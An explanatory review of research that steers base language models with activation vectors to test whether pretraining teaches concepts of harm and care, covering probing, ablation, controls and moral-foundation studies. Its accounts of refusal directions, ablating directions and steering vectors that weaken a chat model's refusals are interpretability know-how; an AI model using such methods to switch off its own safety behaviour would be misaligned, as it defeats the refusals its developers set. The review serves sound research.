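# Steering Base Language Models as a Test of What Pretraining Teaches About Harm and Care

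## Base models, chat-tuned models and how steering works

A base model is a large language model that has completed only pretraining, the first and longest phase of its development. In this phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use post-training to teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, which turns it into a chat-tuned model, or chatbot. Steering changes what a model writes while it is writing, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Researchers steer base models towards harmless or caring text because a base model that responds to steering may have learned its concepts of harm and care from pretraining alone.

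### Predicting text and answering people

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more likely. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

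Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting text well takes more than grammar. In their example, a passage completed by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he is secretly seeking himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Text like that is hard to predict without some model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Novels, court reports and forum quarrels also often describe who hurts whom and who minds, so pretraining should favour a model that keeps track of such things.

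Post-training is tiny compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. Post-training has three parts: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers; preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. For the smaller conversational model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples in the supervised stage and about 260,000 preference pairs.

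Base and chat-tuned models are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining, so their base model was trained on assistant-style text before post-training began. Researchers call this contamination. Some developers release saved copies of a model from each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and follows the changes stage by stage for three of them.

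### What a base model does with a harmful request

If someone types "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and a base model continues the text, the most likely continuation depends on what kind of document begins with that line. On a help forum, another user might reply with instructions or a scolding. In a list of search queries, the next line would be another query. In a crime novel, it might describe the man at the keyboard. All of these are reasonable predictions, and instructions are among them only because people sometimes post them.

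Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) report in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that Llama 2 13B, a base model from Meta, went along with harmful and harmless requests alike. They call the model "unaligned", by which they mean "pretrained". The word means only that nobody has yet trained the model for a purpose, such as serving a user within limits. It does not imply that the model is hostile, since a hostile model would favour harmful requests and this one did not.

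Chat-tuned models rarely continue the user's text. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of 26 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other developers, found such continuations in 0.4% of its checks. According to Marks and colleagues, a chat-tuned model still predicts text, but post-training has made the next speaker a helpful assistant whose traits the developer has refined.

### The residual stream

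The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model used repeatedly in this research, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written *h*.

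Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so an activation midway through the model is the sum of everything written so far. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 33 contributions at the input of layer 16 (counting from zero), one from the starting vector and two from the components in each of the 16 earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Anything a researcher adds to the stream partway up therefore feeds into every later layer and, eventually, the choice of words.

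### Steering with a vector

The usual recipe, which Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) state compactly in *Genesis Steering*, starts from two sets of texts that differ in the concept of interest. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation at the same layer for each text, usually at its last token, averages within each set and subtracts:

*v* = mean(*h* on set A) − mean(*h* on set B)

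The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common. What remains is a direction, a vector that researchers take to stand for the concept. To steer, they add a multiple of it to the stream as the model runs:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes towards set A and a negative α towards set B, and the size of α sets the strength.

An example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. If the average activation is (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones, then *v*, the difference between them, is (2, 0). Suppose a new request has the activation (1, 1), halfway between the averages. With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1), the harmful average. With α = −0.5, it is (0, 1), the harmless average. The second number, which might represent the language or subject of the request, doesn't change.

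The model's output then depends on how its later layers use the first number. Steering a chat-tuned model towards "harmful request" tends to cause a refusal, because post-training has linked the two. A base model may have only a weak link between them, or none.

A related method, ablation, removes a direction instead of adding it, by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*. In the toy case, this turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and it would also turn (5, 1) into (0, 1).

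Studies vary a good deal in how they fill the two sets. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) makes each vector from a single pair of prompts, while Bodin and colleagues average 128 examples on each side. The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Wolf and colleagues could steer a chat-tuned model with a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but that contrast did not push the base model towards declining, so they contrasted good and bad *answers* to harmful requests instead.

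### Why a large α breaks the text

With α = 10 in the toy case, the activation becomes (21, 1). Real text never produced such a value during training, so the later layers were not trained to handle it. Models of this type also rescale the stream before each layer uses it. If the standard length is 1, the original (1, 1) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71), and (21, 1) becomes roughly (1.00, 0.05). The second number nearly disappears, and so does any information it carried. Errors then compound, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. The output often becomes a loop of repeated words or a string of malformed ones.

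Wolf and colleagues describe this mathematically. Under their assumptions, the gain in the target behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the added vector, at least over a middle range, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated questions grows with the square of that size. Doubling a small vector therefore doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. With a large enough vector, the model answers at random and gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The argument assumes that the side effects of steering act like random noise, and their measurements on both versions of Llama 2 13B roughly follow the predicted curves.

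The same α can be mild in one model and far too strong in another, because activation lengths differ by orders of magnitude. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer. Vectors up to a fifth of that length lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. At two fifths, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost as much as 5.2 points, while the chat-tuned version's score changed by no more than a quarter of a point. The steering in the toy example is much stronger by this measure, because α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 1.4.

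### Steering without touching the activations

Two other steering methods do not change the residual stream. The first is search by self-judgement, in which the model drafts possible continuations, rates them for harmlessness and uses the ratings to decide which to pursue. The second is choosing the surrounding text, which works because a base model continues whatever document it is given. For example, Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

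### How researchers score the results

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave each model 100 harmful instructions and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This count is easy to do and repeat, but it misses refusals in other words, which they thought likely with base models in particular. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so they also looked at harmless requests. Wolf and colleagues instead scored each refusal of a harmful instruction as +1 and each instruction fulfilled as −1, so a refusal rate of 25% becomes an average of −0.5.

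To measure a harmlessness rate, a judge, either a person or another model, marks each answer as harmless or harmful. Gibberish counts as harmless on this test, so *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) counts a steered answer as a success only if the judge finds both the target behaviour and normal, readable text. Answers that merely continue the prompt raise a similar problem. *EUDAIMONIA* counts them as non-violations, which hardly matters there because they make up only 0.4% of checks. Applied to a base model, the same rule would give the model credit for failing to answer.

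Questionnaires avoid free text. Yu and colleagues present a statement with a scale from 1 to 5 and record the probability the model gives each digit as the next token. The score is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the digits 1 to 5 get 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the item scores 3.6. This method works on a model that cannot hold a conversation, and it detects shifts too small to change the most likely answer. But a shift from 3.6 to 3.9 does not show how the model would write about a person in trouble.

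For anything other than a questionnaire, a base model needs a frame before its output can count as an answer. The usual frame is a dialogue format, with a label for the user, the request, and a label for the assistant where the model is to continue. Kissane and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in the format of its own chat-tuned version. They got usable answers after they changed the second speaker's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For the older LLaMA 1 7B, they used bare labels and left out the customary introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant, since the model could learn how to behave from that text. A researcher can also write the first few words of the answer and let the model finish it. All these aids mildly steer the model through the surrounding text. Kissane and colleagues warn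 against reading much into exact refusal rates for base models, because small edits to the prompt can change the output considerably.

### What "harm" and "care" refer to

The refusal studies define harm by the contents of safety datasets. Researchers pair requests that an assistant should refuse, from collections such as AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, with everyday requests from sets such as Alpaca. A direction computed from this contrast captures every consistent difference between the two groups, which may include danger to people but also illegality, subject matter or the typical phrasing of test prompts.

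Care is one of the five foundations, or kinds of moral concern, in Moral Foundations Theory, a theory from psychology. It covers kindness and the dislike of others' suffering, and its opposite is cruelty. Fairness concerns justice and cheating, Loyalty concerns allegiance to a group and its betrayal, Authority concerns respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, and Sanctity concerns purity and degradation. Psychologists measure these foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and Yu and colleagues use its second edition for scoring. They build their directions from about 200 one-sentence scenes per foundation and a control set of scenes about ordinary social conventions, so that a Care direction can separate moral concern from oddness or rudeness.

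The theory has critics. Some psychologists hold that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm, which would make Care the root of the other four foundations, and in cross-cultural surveys the foundations overlap in different ways in different societies. The two research traditions also classify cases differently. A request for help with tax fraud belongs in a safety dataset but violates Fairness more clearly than Care, while a scene of someone mocking a lonely classmate clearly violates Care but involves no request. A "harm" direction and a "Care" direction from the same model can therefore differ.

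## What a steering result can and cannot prove

Suppose a base model goes along with a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email. A researcher adds a vector to its residual stream, and now it declines and mentions the neighbour's privacy. It is tempting to conclude that the model had a concept of harm all along. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Everything in a base model's weights comes from pretraining.
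2. With the vector added, the model behaves as a system with a concept of harm would.
3. The vector is too small and simple to have brought the concept with it.

If all three hold, the concept was already in the model and pretraining put it there.

Some steering research starts by assuming roughly this conclusion. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) makes the key assumption that the model "has learned enough information about safety", so that steering only guides it to sample from safe regions. The paper credits this learning to pretraining and instruction-tuning together. The assumption is fair for an engineering method, which is judged by its results, but it isn't evidence of what pretraining taught.

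A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 8 kilobytes, enough to store a page or two of text, so the vector could in principle hold a definition of harm. But the usual method adds the same vector whatever the request, so the vector alone cannot separate requests for a bomb recipe from requests for a bread recipe. If the steered model declines the first and gives the second, the model's own layers made the distinction. If it declines both, the vector may only have made "I cannot" more likely, which requires no concept of harm. How the steered behaviour varies between inputs is therefore better evidence of what pretraining taught the model about harm than how much the behaviour changes overall.

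*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports such variation in an experiment on factual questions, in which three chat-tuned models were steered towards "unknown". The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating one wrong answer. Each model got the same vector for both groups of questions, so the difference came from the model. This doesn't show that the models have a concept of their own ignorance, because inconsistent answers may simply be easier to change.

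### Four levels of evidence

"The model has a concept of harm" can mean at least four things:

- **Readable:** a probe can tell harmful text from harmless text by the model's activations.
- **Movable:** pushing the activations along a direction changes what the model writes in the expected way.
- **Applicable:** the model can use the concept to judge new text, for example to pick the crueller of two replies.
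- **Governing:** the concept shapes what the model writes when nobody intervenes.

None of these guarantees the next. A concept can be readable in a model's activations, yet steering it may have no effect if no later layer uses the information. A model steered towards care might write warmly about everything, including a boast about bullying, and still be unable to pick the crueller of two replies. A model that picks correctly when asked may still continue a cruel story cruelly, because that is the most likely continuation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what villains say as accurately as what nurses say, so a cruel continuation from a base model is not evidence that it lacks the concept.

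Other fields make similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. Some count any internal state that carries information about the world as a representation. Others also require the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and still others require that the state actually affect behaviour. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can contain relevant information in an easily read form and still not affect what the system does.

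### Reading a concept is not using it

Researchers have argued for years about what probes show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that a powerful probe may learn the task from its own training labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much worse it does. If a probe scored, hypothetically, 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, it could reach most of that accuracy without the model representing the concept.

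*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that such studies found a property can be easy to read from the activations yet have little effect on the model's performance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar result with a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations still predicted, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive. One likely reason is that a random network's activations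 still carry some information about which words it received, and "awful" is a good clue that a review is negative. A harm probe could succeed in the same way by detecting words like "bomb", so the useful measure is how much more accurate it is than the same probe on a randomised copy of the model.

Even when the model uses a concept, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for steering. In the earlier toy example, harmful requests averaged (2, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1). Suppose that within each group, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so when the first is high by chance, the second tends to be high too. The second number has the same average in both groups, but a probe can use it to cancel noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first increases the gap between the groups from 2 standard deviations to about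 3.3. The best reading direction is therefore (1, −0.8). Steering along it would also lower the second number, which might represent the language of the request, whereas steering along the difference of averages, (2, 0), would change only the first.

Sadeghi and Becker looked for this split in real models. They built a range of directions from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference of averages, and compared their steering effects when the side effects on unrelated text were equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A weak steering result with a probe's direction may therefore come from a poor choice of direction.

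### Changing behaviour by an unused route

Unlike a probe, steering changes the model's output, but the change can come through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching, where a researcher copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another.

Their toy network takes a number and returns it unchanged. Of its three internal units, the first and third hold the input and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it normally depends only on the third. With an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose the network runs on 1, but a patch replaces the part of its activation along a direction that mixes the first two units equally with the same part from the run on 5. The units become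 (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, yet the third unit still holds 1. The patch took information from the first unit, which the output ignores, and moved it into the second, which is zero in every ordinary run but affects the output when it isn't.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when language models performed two tasks, identifying which person a sentence refers to and recalling facts. They call it an interpretability illusion, partly because they still found such directions after replacing the relevant component's weights with random numbers.

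In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and regard hidden routes as facts about how networks distribute information. The test for an illusion is to remove from a direction everything that has no effect on the output and see whether the patch stops working. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so a correct direction can also fail the test. In the sentence task, the patches in the disputed components produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

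The reply weakens the test more than it weakens the warning. Whatever the patch is called, the second unit is zero in every ordinary run, so a patch that succeeds does not show how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem than the inside of a component, which gives steering research some protection. They still recommend evidence beyond the final change in output.

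A bigger effect is not necessarily better evidence either. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching learned directions with patching the whole activation. In one small model reading film reviews, patching a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation that contained it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way, as when +3 and −2 add up to +1. The usual training objective rewards large effects, so training favors such parts. When they changed the objective to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. A direction computed as a difference of averages is not trained on such an objective, but a researcher who tries many layers and strengths and keeps the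 most dramatic result is also selecting for large effects.

### When a state represents harm

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on philosophy to propose three testable criteria for whether a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters because representations should help explain mistakes. In Harding's example, a model marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that representation should help the model judge the sentence correctly.

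The same test would work for harm. Suppose a base model scolds someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. If a harm direction causes the scolding, the model's activation along that direction should be high, and lowering it should stop the scolding without changing the model's response to a real threat. That result would be more convincing than a general increase in refusals, because it would tie the direction to a particular error.

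It can also be unclear what the state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a puzzle raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, the state could mean "dog" and be wrongly applied, or it could mean "dog or badly lit horse" and be correctly applied. The same question applies to safety datasets, since a direction built from them may respond both to danger and to the stock phrasing of test prompts. One way to answer it is to look at how the rest of the system uses the state. In a base model, the later layers use it to predict text, so its role may be closer to "this is the kind of document where someone objects" than to "someone could get hurt". In a document such as a thriller, someone could get hurt but nobody would object, so only the second meaning would apply.

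Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for representation should be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, by the leading theories, there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats being belief-like as a matter of degree. It judges a model's internal marking of truth by four criteria: accuracy, consistency across rewordings and logical combinations, a common format across subjects, and use in producing the output. A graded standard suits steering research better, since few experiments on base models test more than one or two of these criteria.

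### What the experimenter supplies

A steering experiment always includes knowledge that the base model did not provide, most clearly when it uses labelled examples. The model must somehow encode the difference between the two sets of examples, but the researcher, by labelling them, chose which of the model's many distinctions to amplify. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4, a chat-tuned model, write harmless counterparts to harmful questions. In one variant, they kept only the safe examples whose responses contained some form of refusal. A vector from such examples may capture refusal at least as much as harmlessness.

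Trying many layers and strengths also makes a lucky success more likely. Yu and colleagues pick the layer where behaviour tracks the steering strength best, while Ghosh and colleagues report best-case layers. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers at 10 strengths each, and each of the 320 combinations has a 1% chance of looking successful by luck. If the combinations were independent, at least one would look successful 96% of the time. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers should still choose the setting on one set of prompts and report the result on another. The kind of text used can also matter a lot. Sadeghi and Becker found a direction that steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but the advantage shrank or vanished when they built and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

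Ghosh and colleagues also used vectors from Llama-2-7B-chat to steer Llama-2-7B. When a vector from the chat model works, the base model's later layers must be able to turn it into safer text, and that ability came from pretraining. Finding the direction, however, required a post-trained model. Such a result supports the "movable" claim but provides little evidence about whether the base model would ever activate the direction on its own.

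A prompt can supply even more. If it describes a kind and harmless assistant, it states the goal outright, and the model only has to know how such a character talks. That knowledge still comes from pretraining, but it is knowledge of a role that the prompt has already specified.

### Controls

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) explains that one vector can appear to steer better than another merely because it is longer. A random vector shows whether any vector of that length would cause the change, for instance by making the text incoherent, which a judge may then mark as harmless. Vectors of equal length can still disrupt the model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker matched their directions by how much each one changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

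Random vectors are a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any given concept is about 1/64, so a random push has little effect on anything the model uses. Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as formality or French, are a stronger control because the model has real structure along them. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes how vectors built for harmless purposes can interfere with a chat-tuned model's refusals. If a formality vector increases refusals as much as a harm vector does, the harm vector's effect is not evidence of anything specific to harm. The social-convention scenes that Yu and colleagues use are an even closer comparison.

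Trying a direction on held-out wording tests whether it follows the concept or the phrasing. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a dataset of common facts, which had sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance. An equivalent test for harm would use dangerous requests in polite or roundabout language, alongside innocent requests full of alarming words.

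A base model's weights come entirely from pretraining by definition, but if its pretraining data includes text written by chat assistants, its concept of harm can come partly from those assistants' post-training. The cleanest control is a model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That text still contains moral argument, safety warnings and posts by forum moderators, which are the sources the argument is about. But older models are usually weaker, so a failure in one is hard to interpret.

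### How far a result should move belief

We can combine these considerations using probability theory. In an example with invented figures, 100 of 200 base models have a usable concept of harm, meaning one that can guide what they write. Steering succeeds in 50 of those 100. It also seems to succeed in 20 of the 100 models without the concept, through stock phrases, lucky settings or broken text.

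Of the 70 successes, 50 come from models with the concept, so a success raises the probability that a model has the concept from 50% to 71%. Of the 130 failures, 50 come from models with the concept, so a failure lowers that probability only to 38%. Failure is weak evidence that the concept is missing because steering fails in half of the models that have it.

Suppose better controls, here comparisons with unrelated vectors and new wording, cut the false successes from 20 to 5. A success then raises the probability to 91%, but a failure still lowers it only to 34%. To learn more from failures, the researcher has to show that the method can work on this model, for example by using it to steer sentiment. If screening out set-ups that fail this check raises the true successes from 50 to 80, a failure lowers the probability to 17%.

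| Experiment (invented figures) | Success if the concept is usable | Success if it is not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
| With stricter comparisons | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| With stricter comparisons and proof that the method works | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

Repeating an experiment helps only if the repeats don't share the same flaws. Two independent successes with the basic design would raise belief to 86%, compared with 71% after one. But if both experiments used the same safety dataset and counted the same stock phrases, the second could succeed for the same bad reason as the first, and belief should stay much closer to 71%.

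## Reading harm and care from a base model's activations

The claim that a concept is readable is the easiest of the four to test, because the researcher only records activations and doesn't change what the model writes. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Schramowski and colleagues looked for a moral direction in earlier language models and found that the models arrange moral judgements in ways consistent with people's views of right and wrong. Yu and colleagues cite this paper as a forerunner. Recent studies look for several moral concepts in modern base models, and all face the objection that a probe may only be detecting particular words rather than the concept.

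### Five foundations in seven base models

Yu and colleagues studied the base versions of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B. Each foundation's direction contrasts moral scenes with scenes that break a social convention. In one Care scene, a girl smirks when a stranger drops a phone on the train. The researchers gave each model Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. They measured how far along the direction the activation at each post's last token lay. If the direction represents Care, posts about kindness or cruelty should score higher on it than control posts.

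The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to reproduce those in the other. If control posts score 1, 2 and 3 and Care posts score 2, 3 and 4, each control score has to move by 1, so the distance is 1. The researchers then divided this distance by the typical spread of scores within a group, because raw scores vary widely between models. The spread in this example is also 1, so the standardised distance is 1.

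All 35 combinations of model and foundation met the researchers' standard for separability, but the standard is low and the gaps are small, with standardised distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The standard requires an AUC above 0.55, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen control post. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For two bell curves of equal width, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the conversion AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. By this formula, a distance of 0.16 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, and 0.71 to about 0.69. With equal numbers of moral and control posts, the best possible cut-off would sort 53% of posts correctly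 at the smallest distance and 64% at the largest. The measured AUCs are consistent with this range, with medians across the seven base models from 0.56 for Loyalty, the least separable foundation, to 0.61 for Authority, the most separable.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the directions separate moral posts from control posts. For each combination, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap on the same Reddit posts they used to report it, after excluding layers where the control posts scored higher than the moral ones. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 33% of layers had scores reversed in this way. However, the model could distinguish the posts better than these scores suggest, because applying one fixed direction to the last token of a rambling post is a crude test.

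### What post-training changed

The effect of post-training varied across models. At the layer that worked best for the base model, the gap for Care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for Sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five gaps shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, no gap changed by more than 0.14. Because these comparisons use the base model's best layer, they tend to exaggerate losses and understate gains. The share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B.

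Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training reorganizes moral structure that the model already learned in pretraining. The Qwen2.5-7B result supports this, since the model's moral directions separate the posts better before post-training than after, so they cannot have come from post-training. But the conclusion rests on small differences in separation, which limits the strength of the evidence.

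They also analyzed the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 entries. Ideally, each feature responds to one kind of text. In the base model, features close to the Care direction responded to text about early childhood and safety policy. In the chat-tuned model, they responded to text about atrocities, physical suffering and emotional distress. This shift towards suffering may not come from post-training, because the two dictionaries came from different projects and learned from different text. The labels are also imprecise. One base-model feature listed under Care responded both to a passage on light therapy for disease and to one on altruism in Confucian thought.

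### How the moral directions relate

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether the directions for Care, Fairness and the other foundations all point the same way, which would mean the model has a single detector for moral talk. The study trained a separate probe for each of the five foundations and for a sixth, Liberty. It used three base models from the Allen Institute for AI: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, written by the chat-tuned model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

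The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In OLMo-2 1B, the six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. The directions from six probes for non-moral properties, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013. The moral directions are distinct, but they share a component that an arbitrary set of concepts lacks.

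The comparison favors the moral interpretation, because tense and grammaticality have little to do with each other, while cruelty, betrayal and cheating are all upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common component might be emotional charge rather than morality, but did not test emotional, non-moral concepts, the control that would distinguish the two. The study also has only preliminary evidence that the directions influence what the models write.

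Another check in the paper suggests that the directions depend heavily on the sentences used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in the 7B model from vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. The new Care direction had a cosine of only 0.19 with the original. By comparison, directions for different foundations, built by the same method from the original sentences, had an average cosine of 0.41 with each other. The choice of sentences seems to have mattered more than the choice of foundation, although the rebuilt directions were noisy because each used only five vignettes. A cosine of 0.19 is still far above what chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions.

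The two research groups also disagree on which concepts lie close together. In the OLMo models, Care grouped most consistently with Sanctity. Yu and colleagues found that Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of their 14 models, and that Care was also somewhat separate. Neither study found the grouping of Care with Fairness that Moral Foundations Theory predicts.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which pits Care against Authority. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell the dilemmas from neutral sentences and used its direction as the dilemma direction. The two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of this direction on average, compared with about 4% for foundations not involved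 in the dilemma. The two contributed almost equally.

The paper interprets this as a representation of moral tension rather than a verdict. A model that had not reached a verdict would produce such a balance, but so would a model that only represented two topics, such as pain relief and hospital rules. None of the probes tested for a verdict, so the experiment could not have found one. The remaining 88% of the dilemma direction is also hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that it encodes features of conflict, but finds that differences in style contribute to it, since the dilemmas read like stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements.

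### Word-spotting

A direction can separate harmful text from ordinary text by vocabulary alone. Maruyama and Pace demonstrated this on 39 saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the final chat-tuned model. They posted the work on the online forum LessWrong, where it carries an automated rejection notice under the forum's rule against machine-written text. They call the report exploratory, and its figures should be treated that way.

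They used seven categories of harmful prompt, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime. For each category, they built a direction by contrasting 1,000 harmful prompts with a set of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same collections, these directions already had an AUC of about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model had learned much. As with the random network and the film reviews, the words alone were enough to tell the prompts apart, because the two collections use different vocabularies.

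Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in new vocabulary while keeping their meaning. Scores at the early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. Scores rose unevenly as training went on and were high again by post-training. This later rise is the part of the result that might reflect a concept of harm.

Sentence structure seems to have been another shortcut, besides vocabulary. In another test, each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one of the same structure, and the untrained model scored close to chance, at 0.5 to 0.7. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, the high early scores returned, probably because the two groups now differed in structure. Tsatsos describes a similar finding by Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing and did no better than classifiers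 that only counted words. A word counter is therefore a useful baseline for a harm probe, alongside an untrained copy of the model.

### How far the Reddit test answers the objection

Yu and colleagues' design addresses several of these shortcuts. Their moral and social-norm scenes are all single sentences of similar length that describe something a bystander sees, so format cannot explain the directions. Unpleasant wording is not a general explanation either, since Care scenes averaged −0.07 on a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1, social-norm scenes averaged +0.01, and Loyalty scenes were more positive than both. Reddit posts read nothing like the scenes, so a direction that had picked up only the scenes' phrasing should fail on them.

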